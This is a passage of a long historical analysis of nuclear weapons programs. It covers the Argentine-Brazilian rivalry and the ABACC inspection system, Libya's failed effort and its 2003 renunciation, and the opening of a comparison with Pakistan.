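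Brazil's navy chose centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Its first rotors, made of carbon steel and stainless steel, failed. The engineers worked out how to make maraging steel, a very strong alloy, from a small imported sample, and had to persuade the national steelworks to produce it. By the end of the 1980s, the navy had enriched uranium to 20 percent, according to Goldemberg and colleagues. The air force's work on laser enrichment stayed in the laboratory. Once Brazil could make its own rotors and steel, exporters could do much less to slow its program.

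In a paper for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, John Redick argues that the export restrictions made both programs harder and more expensive but also strengthened a nationalist belief that advanced countries were victimising Argentina and Brazil. In the 1970s this belief helped the people who wanted secret nuclear plants. Redick also thinks the promise of foreign investment and advanced technology later encouraged people inside both countries to press for a change of policy.

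The restrictions eventually harmed people who had nothing to do with the military projects. The US Department of Commerce blocked the sale of fast computers to Brazil's state oil company, its space research institute and its universities. Spektor writes that by the late 1980s, finance ministries and some companies in both countries saw the nuclear programs as an obstacle to growth because they discouraged foreign investors. South Korea's economic planners had turned against Park's project for similar reasons. The same change took about ten years longer in Argentina and Brazil, partly because the United States had no single reactor loan it could use to force a decision.

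### From the dams to the presidents' visits

In the 1970s the two governments argued more about the Paraná River than about their nuclear programs. Brazil and Paraguay were planning a huge dam at Itaipu, and Argentina feared it would ruin plans for its own dam downstream at Corpus. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a study based on Argentine, Brazilian and German archives, shows that Brazil's leaders closely linked the two subjects. When the foreign minister recommended nuclear cooperation with Argentina in 1974, President Geisel wrote on the memorandum that it would have to wait until the two countries had settled other issues, including Itaipu.

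Contact between engineers began earlier. Jorge Cosentino, director of Argentina's Atucha power station, received a Brazilian engineer in 1973 and a delegation from Brazil's War College in 1974. He told them that cooperation would help answer accusations that either country wanted a bomb. This argument became more attractive after Carter took office, because both military governments came to see American policy as a bigger threat to their nuclear plans than anything their neighbour was doing.

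In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels for the dams. The following May, General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina in more than forty years, and the two governments signed an agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. It provided for exchanges of experts and joint research, but neither side promised not to build a weapon or offered to let the other inspect its plants.

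The Falklands War of 1982 brought Argentina and Brazil closer. Brazil was officially neutral, but it handled Argentina's consular business in Britain, helped the Argentine navy with logistics and made it harder for British warships to refuel. Both countries' armed forces began to plan for threats from outside South America. By 1984, Argentine military academies no longer taught that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war.

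The junta wrote privately to Figueiredo about Pilcaniyeu before it announced the plant in November 1983. A month later, Raúl Alfonsín took office as Argentina's elected president. Early in 1984, Brazil's military government informally suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear tests, according to Spektor's magazine article and the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, a collection of documents with commentary. Spektor's longer study instead describes Argentina as seeking such a declaration from the early 1980s and Brazil as turning it down for ten years. Brazil may have proposed the idea and then backed away from it, since the talks lapsed during its change of government.

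In 1985, José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades. That May, Alfonsín's foreign minister proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants and give up peaceful nuclear explosions. He hoped this would reassure the rest of the world without either country having to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sarney's foreign minister liked the idea but had to consult other parts of the government.

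The next few months showed why this was difficult. Brazilian newspapers reported that the army minister favoured developing a bomb, and the Argentine ambassador asked for a meeting to discuss it. On 10 October a Brazilian air force plane left its planned route to Chile and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. When Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu in November, Alfonsín raised his inspection plan again, but Sarney agreed only to a joint working group.

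The Cachimbo report of August 1986 could have ended the talks, but Argentina already knew about the site and chose not to make an issue of it. Argentine officials later told Spektor and his colleagues that their policy was "strategic patience". They understood that Sarney had less control over his armed forces than Alfonsín had over his, and they did not much fear a Brazilian bomb, so they were willing to wait.

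Sarney then visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987 at Alfonsín's invitation. In September he sent an ambassador to Buenos Aires with a letter telling Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium, before he announced it publicly. Alfonsín visited the navy's centrifuge plant at Aramar, near Iperó, in April 1988. In November Sarney toured Ezeiza, where Argentina was working on reprocessing. Each visit made it harder for the armed forces to keep the site secret or to claim that it was none of the president's business, although a president's tour cannot show that a plant is peaceful.

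Opposition parties won the next elections in both countries, and some officials expected the new presidents to drop the nuclear talks. Instead, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil went further. In September 1990 Collor flew to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime into one of the shafts, then told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions. Two months later, he and Menem announced that their countries would set up a common system to account for and inspect nuclear material.

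### How ABACC inspects

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC, has run that system since 1991. It is still the only agency through which two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants.

In 1974 a West German diplomat, Werner Ungerer, proposed a South American nuclear inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on the European agency Euratom. He hoped it would help West Germany sell reactors and enrichment technology in the region, but Brazilian officials showed no interest. In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, suggested that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's facilities without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil rejected the plan and the Carter administration dismissed it, but it was popular in the Argentine foreign ministry, which was having trouble with Canada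 over safeguards. Spektor writes that Argentine officials kept returning to it, but *“A verification cotton” between crystals* says the extent of Findley's influence is still unclear.

Findley and Alfonsín had both imagined that each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other's plants. The experts who drafted the common system in 1990 assumed the same, until their presidents surprised them by announcing a separate organisation, ABACC. If Brazilian officials found uranium missing from an Argentine plant, the discovery would immediately cause a dispute between the two governments, whereas a joint agency could look into the problem first. The agency would also stand between the two countries and the IAEA, which many Brazilians suspected of industrial espionage. A former Brazilian naval officer compared ABACC to cotton placed between two crystals to keep them from breaking.

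ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most have jobs in their own country's nuclear industry and work for ABACC only during missions, when they are not allowed to take instructions from their governments. For *ABACC to the future*, Dunlap (2022) interviewed two ABACC directors. They saw the inspectors' industry experience as an advantage over the IAEA, because someone who works at a fuel plant knows in detail how another one operates. An inspector also has a personal interest in whether the neighbouring country is building a bomb.

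ABACC's inspectors compare each plant's records with the nuclear material it holds. They weigh containers, measure radiation without opening them and take samples to check the share of uranium-235. The agency has no laboratories, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse samples from Brazil, and vice versa. In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections and another 70 visits to check facility designs. It covered 51 sites in Argentina and 26 in Brazil on a budget of about $5 million a year, which the two governments share equally.

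The IAEA takes part in the inspections under an agreement it signed with the two countries and ABACC on 13 December 1991. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who helped draft the common system, recalled that it took three years to convince the IAEA's inspectors that ABACC could do serious technical work. Their doubts were reasonable, since two countries that both disliked the international rules might have gone easy on each other. In the 1980s, some American and European observers had worried that Argentina and Brazil would build a bomb together.

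Enrichment plants are the hardest sites to inspect, because inspectors have to rule out secret production without learning how the machines work. When Brazil opened an industrial plant at Resende in 2004, it refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges, which led to a long dispute with the IAEA.

ABACC's main weakness is that it checks only what the two countries declare. Goldemberg and colleagues admit that it lacks the means to find undeclared material or plants. The parallel program was undeclared, so ABACC as designed would be poor at detecting another one. Contacts around the agency provide part of the protection, since a large secret project would be hard to hide from Argentine engineers who regularly visit Brazilian plants and know the people who run them.

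Both countries soon accepted the treaties they had resisted for a quarter of a century. The four-party safeguards agreement came into force on 4 March 1994, according to the IAEA. In the same year both countries brought into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By then, they had already agreed with each other to most of what membership required.

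### Whether democracy ended the rivalry

Military governments settled the dispute over the dams, signed the nuclear agreement of 1980 and began to warn each other about enrichment. The common account that credits civilian government with ending the nuclear rivalry is therefore too simple.

Spektor describes two schools of thought about the rivalry. According to the first, each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other, and they cooperated only when Argentina had grown too weak to compete and civilians were replacing the generals. According to the second, neither country ever feared the other much, and resentment of American export policy brought them together. Spektor's findings favour the second. He found no compelling evidence that Brazil held back to avoid provoking Argentina, and the scientists on each side did not seriously expect the other to build a bomb.

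The generals cooperated to resist inspections and protect their programs from foreign pressure, so it would be a mistake to treat the agreement as a victory for nonproliferation policy. If politics had not changed after 1982, Argentina and Brazil would probably have stayed on friendly terms, kept their enrichment plants secret, and continued to claim a right to nuclear explosives.

Civilian governments took all the steps that limited the programs. The two countries' presidents opened their nuclear plants to each other, and in 1988 Brazil's new constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, though Brazil still regarded some nuclear explosions as peaceful. Sarney, the first civilian president after military rule, had been unable to accept inspections because the armed forces opposed them. His successor, Collor, had been directly elected and was strong enough to overrule them.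 Brazil gave up the explosive option under Collor, five years after civilian rule returned.

Economic trouble made this opening easier. Both countries struggled with debt and very high inflation in the 1980s, and Argentina's nuclear sector had nearly stopped for lack of funds. Menem and Collor had promised to control inflation and wanted foreign investment, so they had little reason to protect expensive military laboratories. When Collor's government reviewed Brazil's nuclear projects in 1990, it found that nearly all of them except the navy's had already lapsed.

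Goldemberg and colleagues conclude more broadly that outside pressure can slow a program until political change inside the country stops it. They think this happened in Argentina and Brazil, although they deny that either country had a weapons program. In the notation of the two tests, $P$ for Brazil is 1990, the year a former military minister said in the mid-1980s that the country would have its first bomb. Nobody can give a convincing $B$. The army never built its plutonium reactor, and the navy was not making weapons-grade uranium.

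The size of $D$ is equally uncertain, because the same restrictions that held back the German plants also led to the centrifuges. Outside pressure may have delayed a Brazilian explosive by years or brought Brazil closer to one. There is better support for the claim that the programs were slow for many reasons, including poor planning and lack of money, and that Brazil therefore had only shafts and laboratories to give up when Collor took office. South Africa's president, by contrast, had taken office a few months earlier and had to dismantle finished bombs.

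### Enrichment, the submarine and the argument over inspections

Argentina and Brazil have kept the technology that gives them nuclear latency but placed it under inspection. In 2022, Dunlap counted both among the six states without nuclear weapons that could enrich uranium.

Brazilian politicians have occasionally reopened the question of nuclear weapons. In 2004 the science minister said that Brazil should learn how to build nuclear devices, and he lost his post. The vice-president, José Alencar, later praised the deterrent value of a nuclear weapon and stayed in office. In 2009 Argentine officials told American diplomats that if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to make weapons, Argentina would demonstrate its own abilities with a peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Their answer suggests that they took the risk seriously but did not want to respond with a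 bomb.

Brazil's navy is still working on the submarine for which it developed the centrifuges, a project that began in 1979. Since 2008, this submarine and four conventional ones have together cost about 40 billion reais, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), an interview with the admiral in charge. The admiral said the completion date had slipped from 2024 to 2037 because of delays and budget cuts. Engineers are still assembling a land-based prototype of the reactor at Iperó. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited the site in August 2026 and promised to fund the project, three months after his government cut the defence budget by 4.4 billion reais, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행*. Lula said success would help Brazil stand alongside the members of the UN Security Council.

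The submarine will carry conventional torpedoes and run on low-enriched uranium, but inspectors still cannot follow it on patrol to check that its fuel is on board. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw naval fuel from inspection. The stricter four-party agreement requires Brazil to agree on special procedures with the IAEA, which apply only while the reactor is using the fuel for propulsion. A working paper Brazil submitted to the United Nations describes the start of talks on those procedures.

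The talks have not finished. Brazil (2026) told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 that it had consulted regularly with the IAEA and ABACC since 2022 and had received visits from senior officials of both agencies. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has called for strict supervision. The Brazilian navy fears that inspections would reveal sensitive details of the design.

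Both countries have also refused to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. In its 2026 statement Brazil repeated that such protocols are voluntary. The Nuclear Suppliers Group eased the pressure to sign in 2011, when it accepted the four-party agreement as a provisional substitute for the protocol in its members' sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology. Some Argentines would like to sign, but others fear that the protocol would make ABACC redundant and that Argentina would lose its view of Brazil's program. Goldemberg and colleagues share the worry about ABACC and also object that the protocol treats governments as suspects. Their objection is understandable, since they helped to build a system based on trust, but the protocol would cover the gap they identify in ABACC's work.

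Routine inspections continue. In December 2025, six inspectors from ABACC and six from the IAEA trained together on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, according to ABACC (2025). Part of the course took place at Resende, where Brazil and the IAEA had argued twenty years earlier over what inspectors could see.

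## Libya: three decades of failed attempts, then a deal in 2003

Unlike Argentina and Brazil, which had capable engineers but no settled wish for a bomb, Libya wanted one and had oil money but hardly any engineers. Colonel Muammar Gaddafi began seeking nuclear weapons soon after he took power in a coup in September 1969. He gave up the effort in December 2003 and stayed in office, so Libya, like South Korea under Park, reversed course without a change of leader.

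### Looking for a seller

In 1970 Gaddafi's deputy, Abdessalam Jalloud, asked China to sell Libya nuclear weapons. The attempt failed, and Libyan agents reportedly made a similar request to India in 1978, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Gaddafi also approached Egypt and other states about developing a weapon together.

Since nobody would sell Libya a finished bomb, it tried to buy the means of making one. In 1973 it ordered 20 calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes, from the French company Thomson-CSF. The company's managers seem to have favoured the sale, but the French government blocked it. France was not yet blocking all such sales, since another French firm signed the reprocessing contract with South Korea two years later. France also dropped a plan to sell Libya a large power reactor after other governments objected. In 1982 Libya failed to get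 a uranium-processing plant from a Belgian firm, and in 1984 the same firm refused, under American pressure, to work on a Soviet power reactor for Libya.

The Soviet Union supplied a 10-megawatt research reactor at Tajoura, near Tripoli. NTI dates its completion to 1979, while Hart and Kile's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* dates it to 1981. The king whom Gaddafi overthrew had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Gaddafi's government ratified it in 1975, so the reactor was open to inspection. Yet between 1984 and 1990 Libyan scientists secretly irradiated several dozen small uranium samples there and separated tiny amounts of plutonium from at least two.

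Uranium itself was easy to get. Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate between 1978 and 1981, and NTI writes that it declared only 1,000 tonnes and could have used the rest in secret. But according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004), the concentrate contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium, and Libya reported the 1,000 tonnes that arrived after its safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980. It was not required to report the earlier shipments.

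Enriching the uranium was much harder. In the early 1980s a foreign engineer, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, started a project at Tajoura to build gas centrifuges. When he left in about 1992, Libya still had no working centrifuge. In 1984 Libya also ordered a small plant to convert uranium into the forms that enrichment requires. The plant came in portable modules, which the Libyans stored and did not assemble until 1998. Officials then moved it from place to place to keep it secret, and it never processed any uranium.

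### What Khan's network sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist who had taken enrichment know-how from the Netherlands to Pakistan, first offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984. The Libyans turned him down because they lacked the people and the money, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports instead that they thought his information was worth less than they had paid for it. Both accounts come from the report that concluded the IAEA's investigation (IAEA, 2008). Libya had originally told inspectors that it first dealt with Khan in 1995.

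Libya and Khan's network came to terms in 1991, and the network prepared a shipment of centrifuge equipment. The next year the United Nations banned air travel and arms sales to Libya, and the equipment sat in a warehouse in Dubai. The Security Council imposed the bans because Libya had refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. Although the bans were not aimed at the nuclear program, they delayed it more visibly than any other outside measure did.

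In July 1995 Libya decided to revive the nuclear work. Two years later Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges of an old design, called the L-1, and parts for another 200. Technicians ran a single machine successfully in October 2000. Each centrifuge, like each stage in Argentina's diffusion plant, enriches the gas only a little, so engineers link many of them in a cascade. The Libyans planned cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but by 2002 they had completed only the smallest.

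Meanwhile, Libya received two centrifuges of a more advanced type, the L-2, in September 2000. It also ordered 10,000 more, at a price of between $100 million and $200 million, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who wrote the Libyan half of *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (with Perkovich, 2013). She dates the order to 1997, while Hart and Kile put it in 2002. About 3,000 centrifuges running for a year can make enough material for one bomb, so a plant with all 10,000 could have supplied about three bombs a year.

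Khan's network relied on outside manufacturers for most of this equipment. Its middlemen ordered parts from a precision engineering company in Malaysia and from workshops in several other countries, and Swiss, British and German engineers helped with the work. One of the Germans, Gotthard Lerch, later confessed to his part and was sentenced to five and a half years, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011). In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied drawings and handwritten notes for a nuclear weapon. American analysts thought China had tested the design in the 1960s and passed it to Pakistan.

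In the 1970s and 1980s, a few governments could keep Libya from buying what it needed by refusing to allow the sales. Khan got around them by dividing the order among small firms in countries that nobody was watching. The IAEA concluded that his network was "of decisive importance" to the program. But Western intelligence services infiltrated the network. NTI's chronology describes a secret operation to slow Libya and Iran by sending them damaged equipment, with help from the Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers. It is unclear how much this delayed Libya.

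### What the inspectors found

On 20 December 2003 Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had been working on enrichment for more than ten years. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, flew to Tripoli eight days later. At some sites he saw centrifuges still in their crates. Parts for the 10,000 advanced machines had been arriving for about a year, but they were mostly outer casings. Investigators could not establish who was supposed to make the rotors that spin inside them.

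Inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium on some of the centrifuges. Libya said the machines were already contaminated when they arrived, and the inspectors' later tests tended to support this. Libya had agreed to buy 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, but had received only three cylinders holding under two tonnes. IAEA analysts reported in August 2004 that these contained natural and depleted uranium. The agency concluded that the Libyans had never put any uranium into the centrifuges. The only sizeable stock of weapons-usable material in the country was Soviet fuel for the Tajoura reactor, and Russia took back the unused part in March 2004.

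Libya had made no progress with the weapon drawings either. Libyan officials said nobody in the country was competent to judge them and that they would have had to ask the supplier for help. The inspectors found no workshop that had made or tested weapon parts. They could not fully confirm the officials' account because the Libyans had kept few records and the supplier had not provided information. But the account is consistent with a program that had not yet produced any material to put in a bomb.

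In January 2004 American aircraft took away the weapon documents and about 25 tonnes of other papers and equipment from the nuclear and missile programs. In March the IAEA's governing board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. It reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only", a mild response meant to reward Libya for cooperating.

### Why the program failed

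*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) summarizes her book *Unclear Physics*, which compares the Libyan and Iraqi programs and draws on about ten years of archival research and interviews. She argues that rulers like Gaddafi weaken their own state's institutions so that nobody can use them against the ruler. This helps such rulers stay in power, but it leaves the state without people who can plan a complicated project, carry it out and check the results. Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s, in what he called a cultural revolution, just as the nuclear program was getting started.

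Her examples are mostly mundane. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the government could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. It hired Egyptians to fill the gap, but some went on strike during the two countries' 1977 conflict and apparently won better conditions. Telephones and photocopiers did not work. Technicians left expensive instruments in their boxes, fearing the unsteady power supply would ruin them. At the Soviet reactor, they could not filter the cooling water properly, and sand clogged the pipes.

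The government could have trained more people, but Egyptian experts who worked at Tajoura in the 1970s said they had to persuade it to send any students abroad. Those who came back were capable, but there were too few to run a weapons program, so more money did not help much. Libya could pay Khan for 10,000 centrifuges, but it would still have needed hundreds of skilled people to assemble them and keep them running.

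Gaddafi knew nothing about nuclear science, and his scientists told him only part of what was happening. South Korea's weapons laboratory had also exaggerated its progress to President Park, but Park could also get advice from economic planners, the electric company and foreign suppliers. In Libya a failing project could continue for years because few officials both knew enough to see that it was failing and had a reason to report it.

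Foreign obstruction contributed to the failure. France's refusal in 1973 and the UN embargo kept Libya from getting equipment it had tried to buy. But the Libyans would probably have struggled to use that equipment, judging by their record with centrifuges. They spent most of the 1980s trying and failing to build one. After 1997 they had 20 ready-made centrifuges, but five years later they had linked only nine.

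### The claim that a bomb was five years away

Senior Libyans described a much stronger program. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* recounts Braut-Hegghammer's interviews with officials in Libya in 2005 and 2006. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, who was central to the negotiations, told her that Libya had been five years from a weapon at the end of 2003. So did Matuq Muhammad Matuq, who had run the program in its last years. Gaddafi claimed in 2009 that Libya had been close to making a bomb. Other officials told her that it had never been much of a program and that Libya had got a good deal for it.

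Braut-Hegghammer calls the five-year estimate clearly unrealistic. IAEA inspectors thought the Libyans needed three or four years just to start up the enrichment plant, assuming they could find people to operate it. That would have left a year or two in Matuq's schedule to enrich enough uranium and build a weapon from drawings that no Libyan could evaluate.

Her judgement of the program became harsher over time. In 2013 she wrote that it was "rapidly approaching the operational stage", though she also thought that Libya needed several more years, and much more commitment, to acquire even nuclear latency. In 2016 she wrote that it "never even got close". The first assessment is based more on what Khan had promised to deliver, and the second on what the Libyans had done with earlier deliveries. The second is the better guide, because the Libyans could not run even a small cascade and so had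 little use for a half-delivered factory.

American officials also exaggerated the program at first. In December 2003 they said it was much further advanced than they had expected, which made the agreement look like a bigger victory. But in 2005 an American commission on intelligence failures called Libya an "inept bungler". The Libyans who gave the five-year figure had a similar reason to exaggerate, because by then they were complaining that they had received too little in return. They may also have believed the figure, and so thought they were giving up a real weapon rather than crates of equipment.

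### From the first offers to 19 December 2003

In 1992, more than a decade before the invasion of Iraq, Libya signalled to the United States that it would negotiate on several subjects, including its weapons programs. The American government refused to discuss anything else until Libya had settled the Lockerbie case, and gave the same answer in 1999.

In April 1999 Libya handed over the two Lockerbie suspects for trial by a Scottish court, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. In 2002 Libya sent the Americans more messages about settling their differences. They replied that, besides compensating the Lockerbie victims, Libya would have to stop supporting terrorism and give up its unconventional weapons and longer-range missiles in a way that others could check.

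In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, the head of Libyan intelligence told Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, that Libya was willing to dismantle its weapons programs. The CIA joined the secret talks later. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the three governments agreed within six months on how to dismantle the programs. In August Libya accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie bombing and promised $2.7 billion in compensation. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on 12 September. The United States abstained from the vote and kept its own sanctions, citing Libya's weapons programs and its history of involvement in terrorism.

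Libya kept buying centrifuge parts throughout these talks. In October, American and British authorities intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter on its way from Dubai to Libya, and seized the centrifuge parts on board. A team from the CIA and MI6 first visited Libya's weapons sites that month and returned in December. British and Libyan officials drafted a joint statement in London on 16 December. Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned Gaddafi to help settle the text, and on 19 December the Libyan foreign ministry announced that the programs would end.

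### Which pressure worked

American officials gave much of the credit to the war in Iraq. The timing of Libya's approach supports their view, as do some open threats. Shortly after the invasion, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said Iraq's fate should show Libya that the cost of its weapons was "potentially quite high". Rashed (2025), in *From Tripoli to Tehran*, describes a blunter message from 2001, in which President George W. Bush told Gaddafi to get rid of his weapons or the United States would destroy them.

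But Libya had offered to talk in 1992 and 1999, when nobody was preparing to invade anyone over such weapons. Libyan officials resented the suggestion that they had acted out of fear. They told Braut-Hegghammer they had accepted the timing of the announcement because Washington and London needed a success after finding no weapons in Iraq. One Libyan newspaper argued that a frightened government would have kept its weapons, as North Korea had. This is a fair point about a government that already has a bomb, but one that is years away from a bomb risks an attack by continuing, long before it has anything to deter it with.

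Sanctions better explain why Libya wanted a deal at all. The economy had been in trouble since the mid-1980s, and in the 1990s Gaddafi survived coup attempts, an Islamist uprising and an attempt on his life. Some officials close to him argued that the regime would last only if it made peace with the West and sold more oil. The prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said the weapons programs used scarce resources for little benefit.

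But economic pressure alone cannot explain the timing. Libya made its biggest nuclear purchases after the UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, and according to American intelligence reports, the suspension had made such purchases easier. The UN eased the sanctions in return for the Lockerbie suspects, which gave Gaddafi no reason to stop enrichment work. That changed when the United States required him to give up his weapons before it would lift the remaining sanctions.

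The seizure of the *BBC China* came too late to have started the process. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program* reported that, according to a senior American intelligence official at the time, the seizure did not prompt the talks because they had already been going on for months. It may still have affected the outcome. Gaddafi had kept buying for the program while he negotiated, which would have let him return to it if the talks collapsed. Once the ship was in Western hands, he could no longer deny what the other deliveries were for or expect them to get through. NTI reports that Libya opened its secret sites to the visiting experts after the seizure.

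Because the program had made poor progress, Libya had less to lose by giving it up, though Gaddafi may have thought the loss greater if he believed his officials' estimates. But without some other reason to stop, the program could have continued much longer. It had already made poor progress for thirty years, and in 2003 it had better equipment on order than ever before.

The most convincing account combines two of these causes. Isolation and economic decline gave Libya a lasting reason to seek a settlement from 1992. For most of that time Gaddafi could pursue both a settlement and the weapons program, and in 1997 he was offering a deal on Lockerbie while buying centrifuges. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a war over Iraq approaching, he could no longer do both safely. He therefore probably gave up the program when he did because of the American threat, and chose to give it up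 rather than rush to finish it because of the prospect of normal relations.

In the notation of the two tests, $P$ is 2003. The UN embargo delayed Khan's first delivery by about five years. If Matuq was right that a bomb was five years away, Libya could have had one by about 2003 without the embargo, and $B$ and $P$ would fall in the same year. This is the strongest possible case for outside delay in Libya, but it depends on Matuq's estimate, which the state of the equipment contradicts. More likely, $B$ lay well after 2003, or the program would never have produced a weapon.

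### A deal without a guarantee

Gaddafi's staying in power struck contemporaries. In *One Year Later in Libya*, Cirincione and Prasad (2004) called the case a model for ending a weapons program by changing a regime's behaviour without changing the regime, and Bolton also called it a precedent for this. The United States had made it possible by signalling in the late 1990s that it might drop its old aim of removing Gaddafi.

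Libya's negotiators asked for a security guarantee but did not get one. American and British officials indicated that they would sell Libya military equipment, though it is still unclear exactly what they promised. An American official said in December 2003 that there had been no specific discussion of lifting sanctions or of any other benefit. Because the promises were unclear, each side could remember the terms differently.

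Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that his father's hardest worry was that Western governments might one day support a popular uprising against him if he gave up the program. Hardliners and military leaders shared this fear. Saif al-Islam and the reformers argued that the regime would be safer than ever without the weapons. In March 2004 Gaddafi repeated their argument in public, predicting that "today the whole world will defend Libya".

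### Regret before the uprising

The United States restored diplomatic relations in June 2004 and ended its trade embargo in September. By December, Gaddafi was complaining on Italian television that Europe, America and Japan had not repaid Libya. He said that North Korea and Iran had both asked him what he had received in return. He listed what was missing, starting with a security guarantee and including help with civil nuclear power and access to conventional arms.

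The officials Braut-Hegghammer met in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated. The deal had not revived the economy as they had hoped, and other governments still treated Libya as a second-class participant at international meetings. The reformers who had argued for the deal lost influence, and in 2006 Gaddafi replaced Ghanem with a more hawkish prime minister.

Some of Gaddafi's grievances were about status. In late 2009 Libya refused landing clearance to a Russian aircraft sent to collect 5.2 kilograms of enriched uranium, and left the material in transport casks that were safe for only about three months. He seems to have been angry that he could not pitch his tent outside the UN headquarters in New York. But the complaint that Libya received nothing is an exaggeration, because it had gained a good deal by then. France had agreed to develop a framework for civil nuclear cooperation,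 and in 2008 Condoleezza Rice became the first US secretary of state to visit the country since 1953. Libya never received the protection that Gaddafi had wanted most.

### How 2011 changed the lesson

In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and rebels with air support from the United States and its NATO allies overthrew and killed him. He had foreseen this danger in 2003. Saif al-Islam told Russian television that the war was "a good lesson for anybody" and that nobody should trust NATO, as Ludovica Castelli recounts in a 2023 essay for the Stimson Center.

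Iranian and North Korean officials drew the same lesson within days of the first air strikes. On 21 March 2011 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Gaddafi had handed over his equipment like a child pleased with a piece of chocolate. The next day North Korean media quoted their foreign ministry as calling Libya's disarmament a "mode of aggression". In 2016 the North Korean state news agency cited Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi as rulers destroyed by giving up their nuclear programs.

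These statements assume that Gaddafi gave up something that would have saved him. If he had kept the program, he might have had a bomb by 2008, by Matuq's estimate. Judging by the inspectors' evidence, however, he would probably have faced the uprising with an unfinished enrichment plant, and might have been attacked sooner because of it. The speakers also had their own programs to defend. North Korea had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so the events of 2011 cannot explain why it built them. Even before Gaddafi fell, no other government had followed Libya's example.

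The intervention did make later offers of this kind less credible. A government that disarms for the sake of better relations has to believe that they will outlast the next crisis, and the powers that had welcomed Gaddafi back helped to remove him less than eight years later. In her work with Perkovich, Braut-Hegghammer predicted that isolated governments would now keep a nuclear option while they negotiated, and that those with advanced programs would not accept the Libyan terms. Iran's 2015 agreement fits this prediction. The intervention had not made such bargains impossible, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief, but Iran kept its enrichment plants, while Libya had shipped its centrifuges to Tennessee.

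## Pakistan and Iraq: delayed programs whose leaders did not give up

All the governments discussed so far eventually gave up whatever weapons work they had. Outsiders had slowed most of them, but that alone does not show that the delays helped. If outsiders also slowed programs whose leaders carried on, something besides delay must explain the reversals. Pakistan is the closest comparison, because it tried to buy the same kind of plant as South Korea, from the same country and in the same years. Iraq's leader also carried on after Israeli aircraft destroyed his reactor.

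### Two French plants

In November 1974 a French diplomat, Xavier de Nazelle, told the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both Pakistan and South Korea. In a cable of 29 November, which Burr includes in his South Korean collection, the American embassy in Paris called this the first confirmation it had received of the deals.

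After India defeated Pakistan in the 1971 war, Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). He opened talks with a French firm in 1973. Bhutto had already started the program when India conducted its nuclear test in May 1974, but the test gave Pakistan a much stronger reason to continue.

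In December 1975, American analysts estimated that Pakistan could have a simple nuclear device as early as 1978 and South Korea by 1979. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant in January 1976, while Pakistan held on to its own deal for another two and a half years.

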